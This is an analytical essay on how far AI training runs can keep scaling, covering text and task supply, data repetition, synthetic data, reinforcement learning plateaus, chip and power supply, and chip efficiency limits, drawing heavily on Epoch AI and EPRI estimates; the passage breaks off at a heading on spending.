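AI progress has sped up most in areas where waiting for results is easiest to avoid. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Progress in those fields is weak evidence about training a model to run a business or a clinical trial, where results may take months to appear and a three-month training run might end before a single attempt is complete.

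## How much training data and how many training tasks there are

A larger training run also needs more data. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a developer with 30 times as much text can train a model with 30 times as many parameters, which takes 30 × 30 = 900 times as much compute. So if compute grows 5x a year, text has to grow about 2.2x a year. The amount of text on the web grows much more slowly. In 2024, Epoch AI expected it to increase by about 50% by 2030.

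Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, held about 500 trillion tokens, not counting duplicates. That was around 30 times the largest known training set of the time, and enough for a training run of up to 8e28 FLOP. Training GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4e26 FLOP. If training compute keeps growing 5x a year, the largest runs will reach 8e28 FLOP in mid-2029.

Images and video add to the supply. Epoch AI counted roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online, and guessed that each image or second is worth about 22 tokens of text, which adds about 400 trillion tokens. After allowing for sound recordings, growth and errors in these figures, it estimated that the supply in 2030 would be equivalent to 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, enough for training runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP.

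The range is so wide partly because compute rises with the square of the data, so a 50-fold range in tokens becomes a range of several thousandfold in compute. The token range comes from multiplying several guesses. Epoch AI illustrated how the top of the range could be reached by starting with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video. It then assumed that the total doubles by 2030, that developers discard 80% of it as low quality, and that they train on the rest ten times. Doubling either the share of data kept or the number of times developers train on it would quadruple the compute.

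The value of images is especially uncertain. One model, Chameleon, turns each image into 1,024 tokens, while the most compact methods need a few dozen. Epoch AI also found little research on whether training on images and video makes a model better with language. The bottom of the range is therefore much better supported than the top, which holds only if video teaches a model about as much per token as text does.

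### Sparse models need more text

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) objected that text will run out sooner than the 20-token rule suggests, because the rule comes from dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Most of the largest models are now sparse, meaning they use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared models of different sparsity trained with the same compute. The best sparse models had more parameters in total than the best dense ones but used fewer on each token. Each token therefore takes less computation, so the same compute is enough to train on more tokens.

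Nesov read from their results that a model using one in eight of its parameters does best with about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and a model using one in 32 does best with about six times as many. He started from 40 tokens per parameter, the ratio Meta found best for Llama 3, a dense model, which gives 240 tokens per active parameter for the one-in-32 model. At that ratio, a 5e28 FLOP model would have about 6 trillion active parameters and need 1,400 trillion tokens, compared with about 400 trillion under the 20-token rule.

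For a fixed amount of text, the largest run that keeps to a given ratio is

training compute = 6 × tokens² ÷ tokens per active parameter

| Text available | 20 tokens per parameter | 120 tokens | 240 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 trillion tokens | 3e27 FLOP | 5e26 | 3e26 |
| 500 trillion tokens | 8e28 FLOP | 1e28 | 6e27 |
| 3,000 trillion tokens | 3e30 FLOP | 5e29 | 2e29 |

The first row is Epoch AI's low estimate, which counts only text already collected, and the last is its high estimate, which includes private text. At 240 tokens per parameter, the central estimate is enough text for a training run only about seven times as large as GPT-6 Astra's. The largest runs would reach that size in late 2027 instead of mid-2029.

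Nesov is very probably right about the direction of the effect. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern at all five compute budgets it tested. The size of the effect is less certain, because Abnar and colleagues used budgets of about 1e20 FLOP, hundreds of millions of times less than 5e28.

Developers can also respond to a shortage of text by making their models less sparse. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that sparsity helps most with memorising facts, while reasoning suffers when a model has too little text for its size. It recommends denser models where data is limited. These models need less text but lose some of the efficiency of sparse ones. Running short of text would therefore reduce the benefit of each FLOP well before it made larger training runs pointless.

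### Training on the same text again

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text several times. Nesov cites 2023 experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues in which five passes over a dataset worked almost as well as one pass over five times as much text. Up to 15 passes still helped somewhat. Five passes over 500 trillion tokens would be enough for a 1.6e29 FLOP run, even at 240 tokens per parameter. But developers filter web text heavily, and the filtering for FineWeb, a widely used public dataset, removed about 85% of the text. If developers kept only 15% of the 500 trillion tokens, five passes would support about 3.5e27 FLOP. At current growth, the largest runs would reach 3.5e27 FLOP in mid-2027 and 1.6e29 FLOP in late 2029.

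For his 5e28 FLOP model, Nesov considered 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens, but thought this probably wouldn't work very well. A reader doubted that even the first few passes would work well, because the 2023 experiments used less than a trillion tokens, and a dataset of tens of trillions may already explain the same ideas many times in different words. Nesov replied that ordinary scaling laws already account for that kind of repetition, since each further improvement takes exponentially more text. Neither had a test of repeating data at the scale of the largest training runs.

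Later experiments confirm that a few passes cost little, but they found more harm from many passes than the 2023 formula allows. In that formula, extra passes become worthless but never make a model worse. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models on up to 16 passes and found that too many passes do make a model worse, because it starts to memorise its training text. The simplest version of their law adds a penalty to the loss:

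penalty = constant × extra passes × parameters ÷ unique tokens

The researchers concluded that a developer with plenty of compute and little text should at some point stop adding passes over the text and train a larger model instead. In one test with 500 million tokens, the older rule for dense models gave ten passes with 700 million parameters. Three passes with 2.2 billion parameters used the same compute and produced a clearly better model.

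Sparse models tolerate repetition less well than dense ones. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, held the total number of training tokens fixed and varied how many were unique. Repetition began to harm their small dense models at about eight passes and the sparse ones at about four. The harm depended on the total number of parameters, including those inactive on any given token. The sparse models still performed better than the dense ones at 16 passes but worse at 32. Nesov's 14 passes would therefore harm a sparse model, though it might keep some of its advantage over a dense one.

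Jha and colleagues reduced the damage with dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training so that it can't rely on memorised details. With enough dropout, sparse models beat dense ones even at more than 64 passes. No technique made repeated text as good as new text. They also tested whether strict filtering is worth the repetition it causes. One pass over unfiltered web text gave better results than 32 passes over the best 2.4% of it, and they expect a milder filter with fewer passes would beat both.

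### Exchanging compute for data

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how good a model could get with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of text. With standard methods, making more passes over the text eventually made the model worse, and so did adding parameters. They fixed this mainly by raising weight decay, a setting that discourages memorising by keeping parameters small, to as much as 30 times its usual value. Performance then kept improving as they made the model larger.

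Training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions gave further gains. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would have done with 3.75 times as much text. The extrapolated figure for unlimited models of unlimited size was 5.17 times. A single small model trained on the output of eight models kept 83% of the benefit of combining them.

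To achieve these gains, the five models together used thousands of times as much compute as a single pass over the text with a model of the recommended size. The 20-token rule recommends 10 million parameters for 200 million tokens, but each model was 140 times that size and went over the text many times. No company could afford to multiply its compute that much when training on 500 trillion tokens. Kim and colleagues' experiments went up to 1.6 billion tokens, and they predict from the trend that the gains would persist with more text. If even a twofold saving in text held at full scale, it would delay a shortage by about ten months, since the need for text grows 2.2x a year.

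### Text that models write

Developers can also use one model to write training text for the next. This text can be better than the model's usual output if the model spends more computation on each piece. Epoch AI estimates that having a model reason step by step, using ten times the usual computation, improves its output about as much as training it with ten times the computation would.

Suppose a developer uses its best model in this way to write all the text for a successor with ten times the training compute. The successor needs about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. If one unit is the old model's parameters multiplied by its training tokens, the costs are:

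- Training the successor takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 6 × 3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 60 units.
- Writing the text takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, with ten tokens of work for each token kept, or 2 × 10 × 3.2 ≈ 63 units.

Writing the text therefore takes about as much compute as training on it, so the total doubles. At 5x a year, that is about five months of growth in compute. If the developer keeps only one text in ten, the total rises to more than 11 times the compute for training alone, or a year and a half of growth. DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute on simulated games for AlphaGo Zero as on training the model.

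Discarding bad output works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it. A program can run code against tests or check a calculation, so a developer can generate thousands of attempts and keep the correct ones. Epoch AI thinks the same may be true of research papers and stories, which take less work to judge than to write. The case is weaker there because the judge makes mistakes, and more attempts don't improve the text once the judge can't detect the remaining errors. Models trained largely on other models' output can also get worse over time, a problem known as model collapse.

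Mixing in real text seems to help. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model write new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on that text and the original 200 million tokens of real text. The second model was better, although nobody had checked the generated text or used a stronger model to write it. This was another very small experiment, but it shows that generated text can be useful without containing new facts.

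### When reinforcement learning levels off

Reinforcement learning requires tasks whose answers the developer can score. One task provides much more training than the same amount of text, because the model can attempt it many times and each attempt may run to thousands of tokens. But the model learns by comparing its better attempts at a task with its worse ones, so it learns nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. As a model improves, more of a fixed set of tasks becomes too easy to learn from, while some tasks may stay too hard.

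Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how the gains level off. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a public set of about 53,000 maths problems, going over the set repeatedly, and kept 1,000 problems aside for testing. At each step, the model typically made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. They fitted this curve to the share of test attempts that succeeded:

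success rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^B)

The midpoint is the compute needed to get half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For the best method, B was about 2, so training with twice the midpoint compute gives 80% of the possible gain, four times gives 94% and ten times gives 99%. Another tenfold increase would add only about one percentage point.

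Khatri and colleagues fitted one of these curves to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The best method had a ceiling of 61%, give or take about 2 percentage points. That is far below the maximum score of 100%, so the levelling-off isn't just due to the score's upper limit.

The ceiling depended on the training method. In an early version of the method, doing the last step of the model's calculations at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Using larger batches, allowing longer answers, and dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time also raised it. A larger sparse model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Many other popular changes made training faster without changing the ceiling much.

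Each curve describes one model learning from one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues didn't vary the number of problems and left the effect of training data to future work, so their results don't show how far a larger set would raise the ceiling. Their longest run was about a thousandth the size of Grok 4's training. Unlike text, tasks have no natural stock to count, because developers can keep writing new ones or have programs generate them. The limit is how fast developers can produce tasks that are hard enough and can be scored reliably.

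Results from 2026 differ on how soon gains level off. In April, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reported that the model's success rate rose in a straight line against the logarithm of training steps, with no sign of a plateau, and also rose steadily on tasks the model hadn't trained on. But returns still diminish along such a line, because each tenfold increase in training steps adds the same number of percentage points.

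Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, showed why a plateau is easy to miss. They fitted both a curve that levels off and a straight line to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and the fits were often nearly identical. When they extended the runs to 350 steps, a model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on maths and code levelled off. Predictions were reliable for maths but much less so for coding and planning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law will hold for every kind of task. In Craftax, a survival game, its best results for each amount of compute didn't follow a single straight line.

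### Whether it creates abilities or brings them out

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to use abilities it already has, its gains are limited by the base model, and more tasks won't help much. Nesov raised this possibility in 2025, citing Yue and colleagues, who gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. Nesov reasoned that if a base model's success rate over hundreds of attempts is a ceiling, reinforcement learning can't go far, because that rate is still low for many important tasks. But Liu and colleagues reported in the same year that longer training let models solve problems that the base model couldn't.

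Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in the same model. After training on maths, it solved fewer problems from AIME 2024, a maths competition, than before when given 1,024 attempts at each. But on a puzzle called BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, its success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% over 1,024. They explain both results as changes in how often a model uses strategies it already has. If a base model tries the right approach once in 10,000 attempts, it has only a 10% chance of using it in 1,024 attempts. If training makes the approach a hundred times as common, the model will almost certainly use it in that many attempts, and will seem to have gained a new ability.

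Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that the changes reinforcement learning makes to a model's output can be very small. Reinforcement learning had raised a model's success rate on 120 AIME problems from 10% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the answers but used the trained model's first choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model start with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. The base model could evidently write most of each answer, but it couldn't make the important choices. Using its own first choice at the same points gave much worse results than using the trained model's.

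The best evidence that reinforcement learning can do more comes from chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human games and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, it strengthened correct moves that the models already preferred. On hard ones, it brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, although it also strengthened some wrong ones. Because those correct moves weren't entirely absent, the result doesn't refute the view that reinforcement learning only brings abilities out, but it suggests that the ceiling is much higher than a few hundred attempts by the base model would indicate. OpenAI's record also counts against a low ceiling, since its models improved greatly between 2023 and late 2025 while their base models hardly changed.

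Shen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning works better on a base model trained on more data. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the success rate more when the model had trained on more games, and the same pattern held for a language model trained on maths text. The best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose with total compute, from 5% to 32% for one model size. Developers short of text can therefore move compute into reinforcement learning, but the shortage would also make it less effective.

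## How many chips and how much electricity one training run can get

A developer with enough text and tasks still needs chips and electricity for training, and the industries that supply them grow much more slowly than AI does. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's AI chips, expanded its capacity by about 8% a year from 2014 to 2023, according to Epoch AI. AI developers have grown faster than their suppliers by taking a larger share of the suppliers' output, and that share can't exceed 100%.

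### From silicon to a working chip

An AI chip starts as a pattern on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. One wafer yields about 28 H100 processors after defective ones are discarded. The manufacturer then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. This step, called advanced packaging, requires specially trained staff and complex equipment from many vendors.

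In 2024, packaging and memory were scarce, but wafers weren't. Analysts expected Nvidia to ship up to 2 million H100s that year, which would take about 71,000 wafers, or 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity. TSMC planned to more than double its packaging capacity in a year, from about 15,000 wafers a month to 34,000. Memory makers had already sold nearly all their output until 2026. Much of their growth came from switching production lines from ordinary memory, which is a one-time gain.

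An H100 draws 700 watts, but servers, networking and cooling bring the total to about 1,700 watts per chip. Power companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years. Delivering the electricity takes longer: up to two years to get a transformer, about five years in the queue to connect a new US plant to the grid, and about ten years for a transmission line. A developer can avoid some of these delays by building next to a power plant. Amazon signed a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its site in Pennsylvania, but two utilities challenged the deal, arguing that it evaded shared grid costs.

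### The 2024 projection for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that would be feasible in 2030. It calculated the electricity for one run in four steps:

1. US data centres had about 40 gigawatts (GW) of capacity. If this grew 15% a year, it would reach about 90 GW in 2030.
2. Uses other than AI would take about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI.
3. The company with the most AI capacity might have a third of it, and might devote 80% of its share to one run.
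4. That run could therefore draw about 26% of 30 GW, or 8 GW, spread over many sites.

Epoch AI gave a range of 2 to 45 GW to allow for uncertainty in the growth rates. With the more efficient chips it expected by 2030, that much power would be enough for a training run of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP.

For chips, it assumed that production would grow 30% to 100% a year, in line with growth in packaging and memory, and that chips would get 44% faster each year. It applied the same 26% share and assumed runs of two to nine months. In the median case, one run could use 100 million H100-equivalents and reach 9e29 FLOP.

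| Limit in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP), 80% range |
| --- | --- |
| Power at a single campus | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across the United States | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips, at expected production | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Chips, if TSMC made nothing else with its most advanced processes | 1e30 to 2e31 |

Taking these together with the limits from data and sequential steps, Epoch AI concluded that a run of about 2e29 FLOP would be feasible. It expected power to be the tightest limit, followed by chips. That run would be about 200 times as large as GPT-6 Astra's. The largest runs would reach that size in early 2030 if they grew 5x a year, or by that summer if they grew 4x a year. Under this projection, the trend could therefore last through the decade, but not much longer.

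Epoch AI calculated that a training run on a 5 GW campus could do 2e29 FLOP in a little over 300 days, but only 7e28 in 100 days. The largest runs take three to four months, and competition gives developers good reason to keep them short. Doing 2e29 FLOP in 100 days would take about 14 GW, well above the 8 GW in the central estimate.

### Supply since 2024

So far, supply has grown about as fast as Epoch AI expected or faster. Epoch AI had estimated that the largest single campus in 2030 would have 1 to 5 GW of power, and Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, passed 1 GW in 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists that site at 1,037 MW of computing equipment, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Colossus 2 still has more computing capacity because its chips perform more computation per watt.

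According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a doubling time of nine months, or 2.5x a year, for 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI data published in September 2026 show that the record for power has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3x a year. Computing capacity per watt at record sites has therefore grown about 43% a year (3.3 divided by 2.3).

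Known plans imply slower growth. The largest site planned for January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, but the seven-month trend would put the largest site at about 6 million by then. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so any site larger than Hyperion due by that date should already be under construction. Epoch AI could have missed such a site, since the sites it tracks hold only about 44% of the world's AI compute.

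The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is slightly above the middle of the range of 1.9x to 2.9x implied by its 2024 assumptions about production and chip speed. But sales grew about 6x in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024. That evidence isn't statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, called Rubin.

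Forecasts of electricity use have risen too. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US energy research organisation, estimated that American AI data centres could grow from 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030. Epoch AI had assumed 30 GW a year earlier. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centres of all kinds will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% today. Its range for their demand is 60% higher than in EPRI's previous scenarios. These forecasts rest partly on announced plans, some of which companies will delay or cancel, but they make 2e29 FLOP look easier to power than it did in 2024. A 14 GW run would need just over a quarter of 50 GW, the share Epoch AI thought one run could get.

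### How much power the largest run would draw

EPRI also forecast the power for the largest single run, using a simple formula:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in duration × growth in energy efficiency)

Epoch AI's main forecast had compute growing about 4.2x a year, training runs getting 10% to 20% longer each year, and hardware getting 33% to 52% more efficient each year. The power needed for a run would then grow by between 2.2x, the historical rate, and 2.9x a year. Five years of such growth from the trend level of about 80 MW at the start of 2025 would lead to 4 to 16 GW. Epoch AI notes that the forecast doesn't model whether anyone could supply that much power by 2030, and considers the upper end especially uncertain.

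GPT-6 Astra's training run probably drew about 200 MW, if its 100,000 Blackwell chips used 1,000 watts each and the equipment around them doubled the total. The forecast of 4 to 16 GW by mid-2030 is still plausible, since power would have to grow 2.1x to 3x a year from mid-2026 to reach it. But the forecast depends on runs getting longer. If their length stayed the same while compute grew 5x a year and efficiency improved 40% a year, power would grow 3.6x a year and the largest run of mid-2030 would draw more than 30 GW. That single run would use most of the AI capacity that EPRI expects in the United States.

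### Chips sold and chips running

The share of the world's chips that one training run can use depends on the total number installed, not on yearly sales. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because new chips take time to install, only about 16 million were running by then if the delay was one quarter, or 12 million if it was two.

The stock tripled in 2025, while sales grew 2.7x. A stock can grow faster than sales for a while because early purchases were small, but its growth rate gradually approaches that of sales. The table assumes that sales grow 2.5x every year and nobody retires any chips. The power column starts from OpenAI's 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2025. For chips sold in 2026, it uses 0.76 kilowatts, based on Colossus 2 with a fifth added for cooling and other overheads. It assumes that the chips sold in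 each later year do 40% more computing per watt than the previous year's.

| End of year | Chips sold to date (million H100-equivalents) | Growth in stock over the year | Power needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 20 | 3x | 22 GW |
| 2026 | 53 | 2.7x | 47 GW |
| 2027 | 137 | 2.6x | 92 GW |
| 2028 | 345 | 2.5x | 170 GW |
| 2029 | 866 | 2.5x | 320 GW |

If chip sales grew 2.5x a year, AI would need about 90 GW worldwide by the end of 2027 and, by the end of 2029, two-thirds as much power as the United States generated on average in 2023. In 2025, Epoch AI considered more than 100 GW plausible by 2030. Even if manufacturers could make the chips, sales are therefore unlikely to keep growing this fast until 2030 unless the world builds power plants much faster than forecasters expect.

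If spending on chips stopped growing after 2026, the amount of computing power sold would still grow 1.49x a year because chips would provide more computing power per dollar. The total stock of computing power would grow 1.9x in 2027, 1.7x in 2028 and 1.6x in 2029.

### How much the leading developers already use

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The last column shows Epoch's central estimates divided by the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running.

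| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

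Together they used about 38%, or half if only 12 million were running. The rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers, and systems such as those that choose what people see on Instagram. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but their AI laboratories probably had only about half of that.

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If all five developers quadrupled theirs every year while the world's stock of AI chips tripled, they would be using every chip by spring 2029. If the stock grew 2.5x a year instead, they would get there by early 2028. They can't all keep up that pace for long, though one or two could if the others got a smaller share of the chips.

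In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay a rival up to $15 billion a year to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. The deal gave Anthropic more compute without adding any to the world's supply. The price of renting chips rose 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How long one run can outgrow the world's supply

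GPT-6 Astra's training run used 100,000 chips, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. The world probably had roughly 26 million H100-equivalents running in mid-2026, so the run used about 1% of them. It used about 7% of OpenAI's compute, if that compute was still growing 4x a year. In that case, OpenAI could make a run about 11 times as large by giving it 80% of the company's chips, without getting any more.

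If training runs stay the same length, a run's share of the world's compute grows each year by the ratio of the run's growth rate to the world's. If the run's compute grows 5x a year and the world's grows 2.5x, the share doubles every year. The table uses the years-until-a-ceiling formula to project that share, starting from 1% in mid-2026.

| Largest share one run can use | World stock grows 2x a year | 2.5x a year | 3x a year |
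| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.5 years | 3.3 years | 4.5 years |
| 26% | 3.6 years | 4.7 years | 6.4 years |
| 100% | 5.0 years | 6.6 years | 9.0 years |

Epoch AI assumed the 26% share in 2024, and it now looks high given how much of their compute developers use for customers and experiments. A company that had a fifth of the world's compute and used half of its share for one run would reach 10%. If training runs keep growing 5x a year from mid-2026 and the world's stock of compute grows 2.5x a year, a single run would reach 10% of the stock in late 2029 and 26% in early 2031. Even if one run could use every AI chip on Earth, the 5x growth could last only until early 2033. After that, the compute used in a run could grow only 2.5x a year, or less if chip sales had slowed by then.

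If an undisclosed larger run had already used 2% of the world's chips, these times would be a year shorter. Extending a run from three and a half months to nine would get 2.6 times as much compute from the same chips, adding 1.4 years in the 2.5x column. Training on lower-precision numbers could double the FLOP from each chip and add another year, if the developer isn't already doing it. None of these would change the result by more than a few years, because the run's share of the world's chips doubles so quickly.

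### How efficient chips can become

Better energy efficiency lets developers do more training with the same power supply. EPRI reports that computing per watt rose 40% a year, with a range of 30% to 60%, across nine widely used AI chips released since 2019. Across a larger set of 47 graphics chips from 2010 to 2023, it rose 26% a year. The latest chips fit both trends. Nvidia's B200 is 62% more efficient than the H100, or 27% a year, and Google improved the efficiency of its own chip by 67% between two versions released just over a year apart.

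Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones doubles efficiency in theory. EPRI calculated that spreading this gain over five years would raise the annual improvement in efficiency from 33% to 52% during that period, after which it would return to 33%. The actual gain may be smaller, because lower precision can make training work less well, and several developers had already begun using 8-bit numbers by 2025. Reducing cooling and other overheads would help even less. They add 10% to 30% to the power that the computing equipment uses, so eliminating them would save less than a quarter of the total.

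Physics also limits how efficient the chips themselves can get. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the limit for CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's processors. They added up the two main ways that a chip uses energy:

energy per operation = energy per transistor switch × number of switches + energy to charge the wires

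The first term has a minimum because erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least about 3e-21 joules of heat (Landauer's principle). A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times that much energy to hold a bit reliably. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers involves roughly 30 to 3,000 switches, depending on how much extra control circuitry the chip needs.

The energy the wires use depends on their number, their length, how much charge they hold per volt, and the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors allow shorter wires, but the charge held per volt in each metre of wire has hardly changed in 15 years. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, and Ho and colleagues considered 0.1 volts the lowest practical level.

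Ho and colleagues drew values at random from the plausible range for each quantity, which gave a central estimate of at most 4.7e15 operations per joule at 4-bit precision. Energy per operation rises roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this is equivalent to 2.9e14 at 16 bits. An H100 performs 1.4e12 operations per joule, which leaves room for about a 200-fold improvement. The uncertainty is large, and they give a range of 50-fold to 1,000-fold.

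The H100 began shipping in late 2022. If chips improve on it by 40% a year, they will reach a 200-fold improvement in about 16 years, in the late 2030s. At 26% a year, that would take 23 years. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, a 50-fold limit and 40% annual growth, chips would reach the limit in about 2034. The physical limit therefore doesn't affect training runs before 2030, although progress could slow well before chips reach it.

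The practical limit may be lower than the estimate. Ho and colleagues were looking for an upper bound, so they counted only the short wires within the part of a chip that does arithmetic. In current hardware, fetching one bit from memory takes about 5 picojoules, more than 30 times as much as a 16-bit operation. Chips spread this energy over many operations by reusing each number they fetch, but it won't shrink as easily as the energy used for arithmetic.

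Ho and colleagues excluded some technologies that could go further: reversible computing (which recovers energy instead of releasing it as heat), analog chips, light-based connections and carbon nanotubes. Forethought's research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chips close to Landauer's limit could be about 3 million times as efficient as today's, and reversible ones could be more efficient still. Nobody has shown how to manufacture such chips at scale.

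Even at the CMOS limit, a one-year run that used as much energy as the whole world did in 2021, including fuel for transport and heating, would reach only about 1e35 FLOP, a hundred million times the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. If the compute used in the largest runs grew 5x a year, they would reach that level around 2038.

### Whether supply could grow faster

The best argument for a higher ceiling is that power costs much less than the chips that use it. An H100 chip cost about $30,000 in 2024, or roughly $17,000 per kilowatt of power it needed. A gas plant cost about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with equipment to capture its carbon dioxide. Epoch AI calculated that building all the plants and buying the fuel would add about 20% to the cost of the chips. That figure would rise to 40% by 2030, because chips get cheaper faster than they get more efficient. A developer that can afford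 the chips can therefore also afford power plants, and can build gas plants on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

Power companies have also expanded quickly before. The United States added 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010, and China installed more than 1,000 GW of all kinds in a decade. Matching the American rate of 25 GW a year would easily supply a 14 GW training run, but it wouldn't support chip sales growing 2.5x a year, which would need about 80 GW of new capacity in 2028 and more than 140 GW in 2029. China's average of about 100 GW a year, which served its whole economy, would also fall short in 2029.

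Chip supply can also jump. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It shipped about 65% more chips, and they were more powerful on average. One company's best quarter is weak evidence about the whole industry, because its chips use the same scarce packaging and memory as everyone else's.

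A larger increase could come from making AI chips on the wafers that now go into phones and laptops. In 2023, Apple took about 90% of TSMC's output from its newest process, so one buyer can get most of a factory's output if it pays enough. Epoch AI calculated that using all of TSMC's advanced wafers for AI would raise the 2030 limit about tenfold. But this would be a one-time gain, equal to two and a half years of growth at 2.5x a year. After that, chipmakers would have to build new factories. Epoch AI estimated that TSMC could expand its wafer capacity by 27% a year if its investment grew 50% a year. If chips also got 44% faster each year, the supply of new computing power would grow only about 1.8x a year.

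AI might eventually remove some of these limits by designing and running factories itself. Forethought estimates that chip production could then grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth. It assumed that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and could use a hundred times as much, and that solar power could raise the world's total energy supply 3,000-fold. AI's share of electricity has since risen to around 1%, which leaves less room for growth. Even a 100,000-fold increase would sustain growth of 5x a year for only about seven years.

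### Data centres in orbit

Solar panels in orbit could power data centres without a grid connection, and some orbits have almost constant sunlight. A single 5 GW data centre in orbit would need about 12 square kilometres of solar panels, if they turned 30% of the sunlight into electricity, plus large radiators to shed heat. The limit in the distant future is the Sun's total output, and Forethought estimates that capturing all of it would allow a further billionfold increase in chip production.

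Putting a data centre in orbit would also save money only on power, which costs less than the chips. If power adds 20% to the cost of chips on the ground, free power would cut the combined cost by a sixth, and at 40% by less than a third. Orbit would be cheaper overall only if launching everything cost less than that saving. A developer might still pay more to avoid a five-year wait for a grid connection, but the data centre would need the same wafers, packaging and memory as one on the ground. In Epoch AI's 2024 projection, removing the power limit entirely would raise the largest feasible training run in 2030 from 2e29 FLOP to at most about 9e29, the median limit for chips. That increase is less than one year of growth at 5x a year.

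## How long spending can keep rising

Even if suppliers can provide enough chips and electricity, someone has to pay for them. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has risen 3.5x a year, while the computing power each dollar buys has risen 1.49x a year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of 5.2x a year, close to the 5x measured for training compute. In logarithmic terms, about a quarter of the growth comes from cheaper computing and the rest from higher spending, which can't outgrow the world economy for long.

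### If spending stopped rising in 2028

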